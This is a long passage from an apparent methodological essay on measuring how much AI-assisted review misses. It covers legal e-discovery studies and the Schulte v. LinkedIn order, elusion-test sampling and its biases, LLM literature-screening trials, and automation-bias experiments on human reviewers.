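In *Prompting Change with GenAI in Large-Scale Document Review*, Keeling, Mangum and colleagues compared the decisions of Relativity aiR, a commercial generative tool, with those of the human reviewers on 1,600 documents from a company's past legal matter. They worked with the company and a discovery vendor. An advance excerpt of the article gives a recall of 89% and a precision of 85%, while the abstract of the published version gives 83.9% and 84.7%.

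They also compared the tool's decisions on separate issues within the case, where the results were mixed and depended on the nuances of each issue. Checklist review looks more like this second task, and a good result on the broad question of responsiveness doesn't guarantee good results on narrow ones.

Keeling later led a direct comparison with the older technology at the law firm Redgrave, where he is a co-managing partner. Conventus Law published his account of it, and the legal technology analyst Neil Cameron gives a more critical one in *Gen AI TAR*. The two studies share a lead author and a tool, so neither is an independent test of the other.

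The comparison used 45,004 documents from a public archive on the opioid maker Mallinckrodt. A document was responsive only if it contained evidence that someone had complied with, broken or recklessly disregarded federal rules; a mention of opioids or sales was not enough. Relativity aiR reviewed the collection once, and a team of 24 people reviewed it with Relativity's active-learning product. One expert then coded a random sample of 1,000 documents without seeing either result and marked 73 as responsive.

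| | Relativity aiR | Active learning with 24 reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 88% | 64% |
| Precision | 29% | 39% |
| Elusion rate | 1% | 3% |
| Effect of a flag on the odds | × 5 | × 8 |
| Hours of people's time | 18 | 1,123 |

Across the whole collection, the AI missed roughly 400 responsive documents and the team missed roughly 1,200, a difference that is easy to overlook when the results are reported as elusion rates of 1% and 3%.

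The AI flagged about 22% of the documents and the team about 12%, so some of the AI's higher recall comes from flagging more documents. But that cannot explain all of it. Per 1,000 documents, the AI flagged about 100 more than the team and found about 17 more responsive ones, or one for every six extra flags. Flagging documents at random from those the team had set aside would have found about one for every 33.

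The AI saves less time if lawyers read the documents it flags. It would have flagged about 10,000 documents in the full collection. At an assumed 50 documents an hour, reading them would take 200 hours and bring the total to about a fifth of the team's 1,123 hours. The saving would still be large, and the lawyers could remove many of the false flags.

The team's quality check had reported that the team found 100% of the responsive material. As Cameron explains, when a reviewer wrongly marked a responsive document as unresponsive, the workflow excluded it from production and also trained the classifier to treat similar documents as unresponsive. The standard check could not catch these errors because it sampled only the documents set aside. The independent random sample could, because it covered the whole collection, including documents a reviewer had already rejected.

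Keeling's team accepts that the 64% reflects this group of reviewers and its set-up. Better reviewers might have narrowed the gap. For triage in general, the failed check is arguably the more useful result, because it shows that a review can miss a third of its targets even when its own quality control finds no misses.

### How reliable was the expert?

All of these recall figures depend on one person's reading of 1,000 documents. After the blind coding, the expert reviewed again 151 documents that the expert had marked unresponsive but the AI had flagged, this time with the AI's reasons and the passages it cited. The expert changed 10 of them to responsive and six to borderline.

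If those 10 changes were right, the sample contained 83 responsive documents, and the expert had found 73 of them, or 88%. The study reports the same recall for the AI. Cameron points out that the expert's true recall could be lower, because the second look covered only one kind of disagreement.

The AI still found more documents than the team after this correction. Counting the 10 extra documents, the AI found 74 of 83, or 89%. The team found between 57% and 69%, depending on how many of the 10 it had caught, so the gap is at least 20 percentage points. Chance is also unlikely to explain the gap, although the original count of 73 documents is small. Rough 95% ranges for those 73 are 78–93% for the AI and 53–74% for the team.

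The AI's own recall is less certain. The second look covered only documents that the AI had flagged, so each changed decision could only add to the number it had correctly flagged. Nobody rechecked the about 776 documents that both the expert and the AI had passed over. If 10 of these were responsive, the AI's recall would fall to 80%.

Keeling presents the changed decisions as a benefit of using people and AI together, and notes that the expert kept the original decision in most cases. Cameron asks whether the AI corrected the expert or merely persuaded him. The study cannot answer this because no second expert reviewed the changes and nobody tested whether the AI's reasoning could also have led the expert to abandon correct decisions. A fairer design would show a new expert the disputed documents, mixed with undisputed ones, without the AI's reasons.

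Other legal evaluations have the same weakness. The 1,600-document study treated past human decisions as correct, so some of the tool's apparent errors may have been the reviewers' own. In the LeMAJ study, two lawyers gave an answer the same correctness score 77% of the time. Splitting the answers into points raised this to 88%, but raised their agreement on relevance only from 53% to 54%. People evidently agree more easily on whether a statement is false than on what an answer should have contained, which makes any measured recall for missing content less certain.

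### What the court decided in Schulte

In *Schulte v. LinkedIn*, a US court declined to order the disclosure of such figures. The plaintiffs, who had paid for LinkedIn's premium service, accuse the company of monopolising a market. LinkedIn planned to narrow its files with 25 keyword searches and then let Relativity aiR decide which of the remaining documents were responsive. People would check samples of the results.

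*Court Evaluates Generative AI Review Under Established Discovery Principles* (Toal, Chepiga and Gotler, 2026) describes three demands by the plaintiffs. They wanted the court to forbid the keyword searches, to make LinkedIn run the AI on every agreed file, and to make LinkedIn disclose performance figures, including elusion estimates, the error rate and the number of people checking the AI. Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler denied all three in an order signed on 30 June 2026.

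The judge noted that the plaintiffs had never complained that the keyword search terms were too narrow. Processing everything would also have been a heavy burden, since the files of just two of the 19 employees concerned came to about 800 gigabytes.

The judge applied an existing rule against "discovery on discovery", meaning demands for information about how the other side searched, to the request for performance figures. A court will order such discovery only if a party points to a specific deficiency, and the plaintiffs had pointed only to the size of the collection, 204,444 documents. LinkedIn had also already complied with the parties' protocol by disclosing that it would use technology-assisted review.

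Lawyers disagree on how much the order endorses AI review. DLA Piper's *Court greenlights generative AI for document review* (2026) calls it the first federal decision to accept generative AI for final responsiveness decisions, while Toal and colleagues stress that the judge made no declaration of approval. The plaintiffs had not challenged the AI's role in final decisions, as DLA Piper also notes, so the judge did not have to rule on it. The order does not bind other courts, according to ComplexDiscovery's *Federal magistrate judge treats LinkedIn’s Relativity aiR workflow as TAR*.

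The decision is therefore weak evidence that the tool works. The plaintiffs needed signs of a specific deficiency to obtain the elusion estimate, but such an estimate is one of the few things that could reveal a deficiency. They might still find one by other means, for example if a witness mentions an email that LinkedIn never produced.

Parties can avoid the problem by agreeing on disclosure in advance. ACEDS's *You Can't Compel What You Didn't Negotiate* (2026) contrasts *Schulte* with *James v. Cerebras Systems*, in which the two sides agreed on a protocol that treats generative AI as its own category of review. An organisation that buys AI-reviewed work could likewise negotiate a contractual right to an independent sample.

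### From a collection to a single document

Williams (2026), in *From Process to Evidence*, argues that even well-measured recall in discovery doesn't carry over to documents that an AI writes. Discovery begins with a fixed collection in which each document either is or isn't responsive, so recall can be measured against a definite total. A brief written by an AI is a single piece of writing. In Williams's words, "Statistical methods do not apply", and a judgment about one output does not generalise to others.

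Williams adds that a reader can check a false citation against a legal database, but can find a missing controlling case only by redoing the research. New York's courts now offer judges a model rule that requires anyone filing AI-assisted work to review it carefully. If Williams is right, a person could follow that rule diligently and still miss what the AI left out.

The argument is convincing for a single brief on an unusual question, but much weaker when a model produces many similar documents. Suppose a company's AI agents write 10,000 incident summaries a month from system logs, all with the same model and instructions. Those summaries are also a fixed collection, so the company can draw 300 at random, have people check them against the logs, and count how many omit an important fact. If none do, the company can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the 10,000 do.

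In the LeMAJ study, lawyers similarly went back to the contracts, listed what the answers should have contained and counted 857 missing points. The work was expensive and the lawyers did not always agree, but it produced a recall figure for generated text. Williams also asks researchers to measure how often each tool fails at each kind of legal task, which would make little sense if one output carried no information about similar outputs.

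Some of the objection remains even with 10,000 summaries. A failure rate below 1% still allows for nearly 100 faulty summaries and doesn't identify them. Someone about to act on one summary knows only the odds that it is faulty, which may be enough for a routine outage but far too little for a suspected break-in.

The figure also applies only while the work stays the same. Williams gives the example of a lawyer who has used a tool to summarise short documents and then asks it to draft arguments from many long ones. The lawyer's good experience with the summaries is weak evidence that the arguments will be good. For the same reason, an AI company would need a new sample each time it changed its model or gave its agents harder tasks.

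A checklist partly solves this problem for a single document because it sets a definite number of questions. If a safety report is reviewed against 28 items, a careful person can answer the same 28 questions as the model, and the two sets of answers can be compared. The resulting recall covers only the problems included in the checklist. Discovery has a similar limit, since even perfect recall by LinkedIn's AI would have covered only the documents that the 25 keyword searches returned.

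## Audits of what the model cleared

Reviewers who check every flag learn the system's precision as they work, but they must also check a random sample of the material it cleared to estimate how much it missed. Lawyers call this second check an elusion test.

### From a sample to a recall figure

Suppose a model reviews 100,000 documents and flags 8,000. Reviewers confirm 85% of the flags, so the model has found 6,800 documents with a real problem. An auditor then reads a random 1,500 of the 92,000 cleared documents and finds a problem in 15 of them. The elusion rate is 15 in 1,500, or 1%, and recall follows from it:

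estimated misses = elusion rate × cleared documents = 0.01 × 92,000 = 920

recall = confirmed flags / (confirmed flags + estimated misses) = 6,800 / 7,720 = 88%

Another random sample might have contained 10 problems or 20. Finding 15 gives a 95% confidence interval for the elusion rate of about 0.56% to 1.65%, which corresponds to between 515 and 1,515 misses and recall between 82% and 93%.

Even if the auditor had found no problems, the model could still have missed some. When a share p of the cleared documents has a problem, a random sample of n documents contains none of them with probability (1 − p)^n, which drops to 5% when p is about 3/n. An auditor who finds nothing can therefore be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/n, a result known as the rule of three. For a sample of 1,500 documents, the upper limit is 0.2%, or 184 misses, which puts recall at 97% or higher.

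Audit reports often give a margin of error, which can make a small sample sound more informative than it is. *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021) points out that "±5% at a 95% confidence level" just means a random sample of 385 documents. ACEDS's *There Is No One Size Fits All Sample Size* gives an example with a sample of about that size. Reviewers have found 4,000 responsive documents, and a check of 383 of the 100,000 unreviewed ones turns up five more. The unreviewed documents could contain anywhere from 400 to 3,000 responsive ones, so recall could be anywhere from 57% to 91%.

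Recall can also vary widely at the same elusion rate. Suppose the model searches the 100,000 documents for a rarer problem and flags 2,000, of which 500 are real. If the elusion rate is again 1%, the 98,000 cleared documents contain about 980 problems, and recall is only 34%.

### Problems lost after the flag

Recall calculated this way does not count real problems that the model flagged but a reviewer wrongly dismissed. The team's quality check in the Mallinckrodt comparison missed such errors.

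ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* gives an invented example with five million documents, in which auditors sample each pile separately.

| Pile | Documents | Sample | Responsive in the sample | Estimated responsive documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers marked responsive | 250,000 | 500 | 450 | 225,000 |
| Reviewers marked not responsive | 750,000 | 500 | 200 | 300,000 |
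| Nobody reviewed | 4,000,000 | 2,000 | 40 | 80,000 |

An elusion test uses only the sample from the unreviewed pile and counts all 250,000 documents that reviewers marked responsive as correct, which gives a recall of 250,000 / 330,000, or 76%. With all three samples, recall is 225,000 / 605,000, or 37%. Nearly all of the drop comes from the 300,000 responsive documents that reviewers saw and rejected.

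An error rate of 40% among rejected documents is very high, and Douglas Forrest, who wrote the article, advises plaintiffs' lawyers, who usually benefit from stricter tests. But the three samples follow a 2018 court order in an antitrust case over chicken prices, and judges have since required samples from all three piles in lawsuits against Uber and over insulin prices.

In checklist triage, the rejected documents are the flags that reviewers dismissed. The example with 8,000 flags has 1,200 of these. Even if a fifth of them were real problems, recall would fall only from 88% to 85%. Dismissed flags matter more when precision is low, as in the earlier example with 12,000 checks.

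### One collection, two kinds of audit

O'Halloran, McManus and colleagues (2024), in *Comparison of Tools and Methods for Technology-Assisted Review*, tried both kinds of audit on 169,000 documents from a lawsuit over the collapse of an Irish insurer. The team included Maura Grossman, who wrote the order in the chicken case. Ten barristers, paid commercial rates, searched for ten categories of document with each of two active-learning tools. They stopped after three consecutive batches of 200 documents with fewer than 5% relevant.

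The researchers tested one of the tools, a leading commercial product, with the elusion test its maker recommends. They also had an independent reviewer judge a blind sample that included documents the barristers had accepted, documents they had rejected and documents they had never seen.

*Factors Affecting the Performance of Reviewers in a Large-Scale Technology-Assisted Review Project*, by Harbison, Grossman and colleagues, reports the commercial tool's recall for the six categories in which the elusion test was done twice, once by the barristers who had reviewed the category and once by a different pair.

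| Category | Blind mixed sample | Elusion test, same barristers | Elusion test, different barristers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 94% | 94% |
| 3 | 88% | 89% | 98% |
| 4 | 54% | 40% | 54% |
| 5 | 25% | 40% | 32% |
| 7 | 43% | 67% | 93% |
| 9 | 59% | 91% | 40% |
| Average | 57% | 70% | 69% |

When the same barristers did the elusion test, it gave the higher figure in five of the six categories. Using different people did not fix this. In category 10, which had no blind test, recall was 89% with one pair of auditors and 15% with the other. With differences that large, the elusion figure may depend more on who reads the sample than on the tool.

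The size of the overestimate is uncertain. ACEDS quotes somewhat lower blind figures from O'Halloran and colleagues' paper, including 69% for category 3, compared with the 88% that Harbison and colleagues give. Grossman and her co-author Gordon Cormack also developed the competing tool, which beat the commercial one in all six blind tests. The documents are confidential, so outsiders cannot repeat the judgments.

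### What the auditor knows

Harbison and colleagues blame the high recall figures from elusion tests on incentives. Auditors reading an elusion sample know that the documents have already been set aside as irrelevant, and each relevant one they find lowers the recall their side can report. They may therefore apply a stricter definition of relevance than the original reviewers did, perhaps without realising it. Category 6 had an ambiguous definition, so auditors could justify rejecting almost every document in the sample, and its two elusion tests gave recall of 98% and 100%.

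Context can also have the opposite effect. *Impact of Review-Set Selection on Human Assessment for Text Classification* (Roegiest and Cormack, 2016) reports a laboratory experiment in which people judged the same documents among different surrounding documents. They judged 54% relevant when the surrounding documents were randomly sampled or were ones the classifier was unsure about, but only 42% when the surrounding documents were likely to be relevant. This effect alone should lead an auditor who reads mostly irrelevant material to find more misses. In a real audit, nobody can tell how far the two biases cancel out.

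A blind mixed sample deals with both, because the auditor sees cleared and flagged documents mixed together and doesn't know which answer would look good. Cormack, Grossman and colleagues (2024), in *Unbiased Validation of Technology-Assisted Review for eDiscovery*, go further and build the blind judgments into the review itself. A checklist team could do the same by adding cleared sections to a reviewer's ordinary queue, but it would have to hide the model's verdicts on all the sections used in the audit, including the flagged ones.

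The flagged sections included in the audit also help measure how many problems the auditor misses. Suppose the auditor in the first example recognises only 70% of the problems that other reviewers have confirmed. If the auditor overlooks the same share in cleared documents, the estimate rises from 920 misses to about 1,310, and recall falls to 84%. Recall could be lower still, since problems the model missed may be harder for people to see too.

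False finds have the opposite effect, making the recall estimate too low, and the error grows as the problem gets rarer. An auditor who wrongly reports a problem in 0.5% of sound documents would produce about seven of the 15 finds by mistake, and true recall would be about 94%.

Few auditors are likely to be even that accurate on questions of relevance. When pairs of barristers in the Irish case judged the same documents after the same briefing, they agreed on 56% to 97% of them, depending on the review. Quality-control lawyers disagreed with the barristers about as often as the barristers did with each other. Agreement should be much higher on a question such as "Does the report give the number of people in the comparison group?"

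### Screening research literature

A systematic review tries to collect every study on a question, often to guide medical treatment. Database searches return thousands of records, and screeners read the titles and abstracts to decide which studies to read in full. Nobody normally rechecks the studies they exclude, and wrongly excluding one can change the review's conclusion. Researchers in this field therefore routinely measure recall, the share of relevant studies that screening keeps. Cochrane, a leading authority on medical reviews, requires 99% recall from any tool that replaces human screening.

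*Evaluating Large Language Models for Literature Screening* (Sandner, Fontana and colleagues, 2025) compared 14 approaches from 11 publications and found none that consistently met this standard. Recall ranged from 41% to 97%. The six best approaches, with recall of 95% or more, would still have saved people from screening 48–79% of the records. Its literature search dates from June 2024, so the results mostly describe GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and are a poor guide to current models.

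The lowest score came from a design much like a checklist. GPT-4 judged each eligibility criterion separately, and a record was excluded if it failed any of them, so one mistaken "no" was enough to exclude a relevant study. This design found 41% of the relevant records, compared with 51% when GPT-4 judged all the criteria together. With only 40 relevant records, the difference could be due to chance.

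Newer models did about as well as people in a harder test. *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review* (Figalová, Huestegge and Böckler-Raettig, 2026) compared how they screened 1,131 records for a review of what gaze means in social interaction. Studies that only tracked eye movements didn't qualify, so screeners had to judge how each study's authors understood gaze. The review lead screened every record, four student assistants divided the same records among themselves, and models made seven complete runs. Full-text reading later confirmed 316 studies as eligible.

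| Who screened | Eligible studies found, of 316 | Records kept for full reading |
|---|---|---|
| Review lead | 262 | 42% |
| GPT-5.4, about 100 records at a time | 261 | 44% |
| GPT-5.4, all records at once | 211 | 35% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, about 100 records at a time | 265 | 57% |
| Two identical GPT-5.4 runs combined | 276 | 48% |
| Review lead and GPT-5.4 combined | 307 | 57% |
| Review lead and students combined | 310 | 57% |

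The lead and GPT-5.4 each missed about one study in six, so a requirement to find 99% of studies would rule out a single expert as well as the model here. GPT-5.4 found far fewer studies when it received all the records at once, but the comparison was not designed to isolate the effect of batch size.

Combining screeners helped most when they made different mistakes. The lead and GPT-5.4 together missed nine of the 316 studies, while two runs of GPT-5.4 together missed 40. Those two runs had the same instructions and almost the same recall, yet they disagreed on 94 records, and 29 eligible studies were kept by only one of them. An audit of one run can therefore estimate how many documents the next run will miss, but not which ones.

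The overlap between two screeners gives a rough estimate of how many studies both missed, without an audit. The students found 212 of the lead's 262 studies, or 81%. If they also found 81% of all eligible studies, their total of 260 implies that about 321 exist, close to the 316 that the researchers confirmed. The same calculation for the two GPT-5.4 runs gives 277, which would mean that they had missed only one study between them instead of 40. The method assumes that the screeners' errors are independent, but two runs of the same model share many errors.

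### Using one model to check another's exclusions

A different model might make different mistakes. In *Multi-AI Model Triage in Literature Reviews Concentrates Human Review*, presented in November 2026, Witkowski, Martin and colleagues tested this on 26,778 records from five medical reviews. They used a small model that can run on a local computer to rescreen every record that a stronger model had excluded.

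In some reviews, the small model recovered 60–75% of the relevant studies that the stronger model had missed. Recall rose from 96.3% to 98.9% in a review of chronic liver disease and from 94.1% to 97.3% in a cancer review, though the cancer figures imply a recovery of about 54%, which is below that range. In other reviews, the small model mostly repeated the stronger model's mistakes and recovered 5–26% of the missed studies.

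The "stronger" model was GPT-5 nano, a small and cheap model by current standards, so the test is weak evidence on whether a small model can catch a leading model's errors. The researchers also treated the human screeners' decisions as correct. If those screeners missed relevant studies as often as Figalová and colleagues' screeners did, some of the models' apparent false alarms were in fact relevant studies.

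In a second arrangement, three models screened every record, and people looked only at those on which the models disagreed. In the cancer review, human screeners had kept 38% of the records that all three models excluded. The models excluded few records there, so the 38% doesn't by itself imply poor recall, but it shows that agreement between models isn't a safe substitute for an audit. A team could instead check by hand a random sample of the records the second model cleared, which would also show whether its mistakes differ from the first model's.

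### Misses that nobody verified

The recall figures for the gaze review are probably too high. A study could count among the 316 only if at least one of four screeners (the lead, the students, one GPT-5.4 run and one Gemini 3 run) kept its record and the lead then read the full text. All four excluded 209 records, so nobody read those studies, and the researchers could not obtain another 63. Any eligible studies in either group are missing from the total used to measure recall.

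This is called partial verification. Figalová and colleagues acknowledge the problem and give some evidence of its size. A later GPT-5.4 run kept 13 of the 209 records. When the researchers looked again at those 13 abstracts, they found that 11 were clearly irrelevant but two should have gone forward to full reading.

Partial verification also favours the screeners whose choices determined the reference. A study could become one of the 316 if only the lead had kept it, but not if only Gemini 3.1 Pro had kept it. The lead also made all the final eligibility decisions, which may have given human screening a further advantage.

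The 209 records probably matter less than the 4,160 that the lead discarded on their titles alone before the comparison began. Nobody measured the accuracy of that screen. If 5% of the 209 were eligible, the lead's recall would fall only from 83% to 80%, but if just 1% of the 4,160 were eligible, the lead's overall recall would be about 73%. Recall multiplies across stages, so a search that finds 50% of the relevant documents and a review that keeps 70% of those give an overall recall of 35%.

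A checklist system has the same gap if people check only the documents that at least one of several models flagged. To close it, they have to read a random sample of the documents that all the models cleared. In the gaze review, if a random sample of 60 of the 209 excluded studies had contained no eligible ones, the 209 would probably have included at most about ten misses.

### How large an audit must be

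An audit that measures ordinary problems well can be nearly useless for finding rare, serious ones. Suppose that 10 of the 92,000 cleared documents in the first example contain a serious problem. If the auditor reads a share q of the documents at random, the chance of including at least one of the 10 is 1 − (1 − q)^10. For the sample of 1,500, that chance is 15%. To raise it to 95%, the auditor would have to read about 23,800 documents, which would take roughly 800 hours at two minutes each.

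An audit can find more violations in a sample of the same size by drawing suspicious documents more often. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at the social media company Pinterest that uses a risk score to set each item's chance of entering a daily sample. The system weights each result by the inverse of that chance, which keeps the estimate of prevalence unbiased. For the same number of labels, the sample contained 6 to 11 times as many violations as one chosen by views alone.

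In the example, suppose six of the 10 serious problems are among the 5,000 cleared documents that a risk score ranks highest. The auditor could read 1,000 of those and 500 of the other 87,000. For the same amount of work as before, the chance of finding at least one serious problem rises from 15% to 74%. In the estimate, each serious problem found among the high-risk documents counts as five, and each one found among the rest counts as 174.

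A poor risk score makes the audit less precise but doesn't bias it, as long as every document has some chance of selection. When Dobi and colleagues severely degraded the score in a simulation, the average estimate hardly changed, but its range of uncertainty widened by 63%. A risk score also does little to catch the confident mistakes that Wang found in answers about company filings. If the other four serious problems receive low risk scores, the 500 documents read from the low-risk group have only about a 2% chance of including any of them.

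## Experiments on reviewers who are shown a machine's verdict

A team can use an audit to count the problems its model cleared, but not to determine how many of them a person would have caught without the model's verdict. That requires an experiment in which some people see the machine's output and others do the same work without it. Aviation psychologists ran such experiments in the 1990s, when cockpit computers were taking over work that pilots had done by hand.

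### Eighty students and a flight simulator

In *Automation*, a report for NASA, Skitka describes an experiment with 80 students who each flew eight short simulated flights. They had to keep a symbol on a moving target with a joystick and press a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point on a map, which happened 100 times in all. Half the students had an automated aid that announced these events and told them which button to press. The researchers told these students that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and the map were always right.

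The aid gave no message for six events and a wrong instruction for another six. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events it didn't report, compared with 0.18 for students without it. They also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, although the gauge or map that contradicted the instruction was on the same screen.

Human-factors researchers such as Meyer, Dixon and Wickens call the two habits behind these errors compliance and reliance. Compliance means acting when an alarm sounds, and reliance means carrying on as normal while it is silent. For a person reviewing a model's checklist results, compliance is accepting a flag and reliance is leaving cleared material alone. A reviewer can be rightly suspicious of flags and still trust cleared material too much.

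Even so, the aid helped overall.

| What the aid did | Events | Correct with the aid | Correct without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the right instruction | 88 | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Stayed silent | 6 | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| Gave a wrong instruction | 6 | 2.1 | about 6 |
| All events | 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

The "about 6" is calculated from the totals. Any button press counted as noticing a silent event, which is a looser standard than the one for the 88 ordinary events, so only comparisons within a row are fair.

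The published version gave a more negative impression. The abstract of *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) says that people without the aid outperformed those who had it. *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (Aviation Today, 2000) described the gap as a cause for alarm about cockpit design. Both descriptions fit the 12 events on which the aid failed, but not the total across all events.

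By these averages, the aid would have done more harm than good if it had failed on more than about 20% of events, compared with 12% in the experiment. A right instruction added about 0.13 correct responses per event, while a failure removed about 0.52, averaged over both kinds of failure. This estimate assumes that students would have treated a less reliable aid in the same way, and that every event matters equally. In the break-even formula, the aid raised c and lowered h₁.

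The students underrated the aid, estimating that it announced about 81% of events when it announced 94%. Errors were more common among students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for watching the gauges and the map. That feeling correlated with both omission errors (0.44) and commission errors (0.66). Telling reviewers that a model makes mistakes may therefore do little good if they still regard checking the cleared material as the model's job.

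### Attention, and what training can change

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviews the experiments on complacency and concludes that it occurs when people have several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for attention. In the simulator, the joystick task needed constant attention, so it was reasonable for students to look less often at gauges that the automation was also monitoring. In checklist review, the competing task is checking the flags, and a reviewer with 400 flags has little attention left for the sections the model cleared.

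This makes "over-reliance" a slightly misleading name for the problem. In a paper on alerting systems, Alberdi and colleagues (2009) warn that the term can encourage ineffective remedies. Organisations tend to respond with training or new procedures, which don't address every cause.

Skitka's second experiment supports that warning. The 144 students worked in the same simulator, alone or in pairs, and all had the aid. Some were told that they could check the aid's instructions against the gauges, and others were told that they must. A third group was also told about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them. For half the students, the word "Verify" appeared beside every instruction.

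The explanation of the two errors cut commission errors to 2.59 out of six, from 3.84 in the group with ordinary training. Neither a second crew member nor the "Verify" prompt reduced commission errors, and omission errors stayed at about 1.85 out of six in every condition.

The difference makes sense, because people can check a wrong instruction when they receive it, but nothing prompts them to check when the machine fails silently. Under Article 14 of the EU AI Act, overseers should remain aware of automation bias, and this evidence suggests that awareness would help mostly with wrong flags. Students pressing buttons are doing a very different task from experts reading reports, but a team that relies on a second reader or a printed reminder should test whether it works.

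### Wrong advice or misplaced trust?

Training in AI did not fully protect doctors from bad advice either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All 44 doctors had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the doctors, the researchers had put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations.

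Doctors shown unaltered recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those shown the partly wrong set scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with the unaltered recommendations and 76.1% with the partly wrong set.

These averages understate the effect because half the recommendations in the second group were unaltered. If the doctors in that group did as well on those as the first group did, their reasoning score on the three altered cases was only about 62%.

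This result may show the effect of wrong information rather than automation bias. Doctors will also diagnose less accurately if they receive a false laboratory result, and few people would call that a bias.

The trial had no group working without recommendations, so it cannot show whether the wrong advice made doctors less accurate than they would have been alone. If unaided doctors would also have scored 62% on the altered cases, the only harm was that the wrong advice replaced good advice. If they would have scored 80%, the wrong advice led many of them away from answers they would have reached alone. The simulator experiment can better distinguish these possibilities because it had an unaided group and gave everyone accurate gauges to check.

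A reviewer may accept a wrong clearance because they defer to the tool's verdict despite having better evidence in front of them, or because they have nothing to check the verdict against. Changing how the tool presents its verdict might help in the first case, but in the second the reviewer needs another source of information.

### Evidence without the verdict

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested ways of presenting a model's work. They started from a problem OpenAI had found in 2024 with CriticGPT, a model that pointed out bugs in code written by other models. CriticGPT did better than individual people, but people who used it did no better than CriticGPT alone. When a critic outperforms its users, they can improve on its results only if they know when to overrule it.

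The researchers, most of them at Google DeepMind, therefore looked for cases in which people were still better than the model. The task was to judge whether a sentence from a reply by Google's Gemini was accurate. A version of Gemini trained for fact-checking searched the web, quoted evidence and gave a verdict on each of 1,918 sentences. The researchers ran it 50 times per sentence, discarded badly formatted runs and used agreement among the rest as a measure of its confidence.

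The model judged 87.7% of the sentences correctly. People from an online panel were right 75.1% of the time individually, and their majority answer was right 80.6% of the time. But on the 280 sentences where the model's confidence was 62% or lower, it was right only 60.5% of the time, compared with 71.3% for the majority answer. Sending those 280 to people and accepting the model's verdict on the rest gave 89.3% accuracy, higher than either achieved alone. The researchers chose the 62% threshold using the same sentences, so the gain might be a little smaller on new ones.

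The gain is about 30 sentences. About 125 of the model's roughly 236 errors were in sentences it was confident about. No reviewer would see those sentences under this arrangement, so better reviewers could not correct the errors in them. The same is true of the confident errors about company filings that Wang found.

The researchers next showed separate groups of people different parts of the model's work on the sentences it was unsure about. The table gives three of the ten conditions. The 45% is an estimate from the other figures in its row.

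| What people saw | Correct when the model was right | Correct when the model was wrong | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the model | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and selected quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| The same, with reasoning and verdicts | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

Showing everything helped most when the model was right and did the most harm when it was wrong, so it brought no significant gain overall. With only the search results and quotations, people did better when the model was right and no worse when it was wrong. Search results alone left accuracy at 68.7%, so the selection of quotations mattered. Accuracy was 64.9% when people saw the model's arguments for both possible verdicts, perhaps because they had twice as much text to read and ignored it.

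People who saw a verdict and a confidence score, without any reasoning, also did significantly worse than unaided people when the model was wrong, even though the screens carried several warnings that the model could be misleading. A bonus worth an hour's pay for accurate work made people slower but did not reduce over-reliance.

Every kind of assistance increased the time per sentence. People were slowest with search results alone, and the display with quotations was also among the slower ones. In a later round with quotations, people completed about 15 sentences an hour. Unaided people had earlier completed 25 an hour, but on the full set of sentences, most of which were easier. The quotations therefore probably slow people down less than that comparison suggests.

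In that later round, majority answers from people with quotations raised the accuracy of the whole arrangement to 91.3%. Practice may explain part of the increase, because earlier participants could return. When the researchers tested the more experienced pool again, unaided people brought the arrangement to 90.3%, and quotations no longer helped significantly. The full display with a confidence score now lowered individual accuracy on the low-confidence sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%. A display that helps new reviewers may therefore stop helping the same people a few months later, or even make them less accurate. The sessions lasted at most a few hours, so they did not test how attention declines over long approval sessions.

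A checklist tool could easily print the item and the quotation without the model's answer, but a reviewer who receives only flagged passages can guess the answer. People in the DeepMind experiment could not, because they received every sentence the model was unsure about, whichever answer it leaned towards. Mixing some cleared passages into the queue, as in a blind audit, would similarly hide the verdict but add reading time. When content is missing, the tool has no quotation to show, so the reviewer would need a list of the places where the missing fact should be.

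### Few cases where people can help

Routing by confidence works only if people are often right where the model is wrong. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) measured how often that happens on 1,886 items, including questions about long texts, graduate-level science questions and deception-detection tasks. Jain led this project too, so it is a follow-up rather than an independent check.

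The model was GPT-5-mini, and more than 420 people from an online panel answered the same items. On the 952 items used for the main test, the model was right 68.9% of the time and the people's majority answer was right 49.9% of the time. The best way of routing items by confidence reached 69.3%, a gain of 0.4 points over the model alone, or about four items. The researchers estimated that the study had only a 5% chance of detecting an effect that small, so there may have been no gain.

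People were right and the model wrong on 8.9% of items. Perfect routing would therefore have been right on about 78%, and routing by confidence captured less than a twentieth of the available gain. In the three sets about deception, the model's confidence did not indicate whether its answer was right. On one of those sets, people did as well as the model, but they tended to catch manipulation while the model caught technical threats. Routing by type of problem might use that difference better than routing by confidence.

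The low-confidence items help explain why the two studies disagree. DeepMind's participants beat the model by 11 points on the sentences it was unsure about. In the follow-up, people scored 28.4% on the model's least confident items and the model scored 37.7%, so handing those items to people would usually have lowered accuracy. Many of the questions needed specialist knowledge that online panel members lack. An oversight team of experts might do much better, but it would have to test this on its own material.

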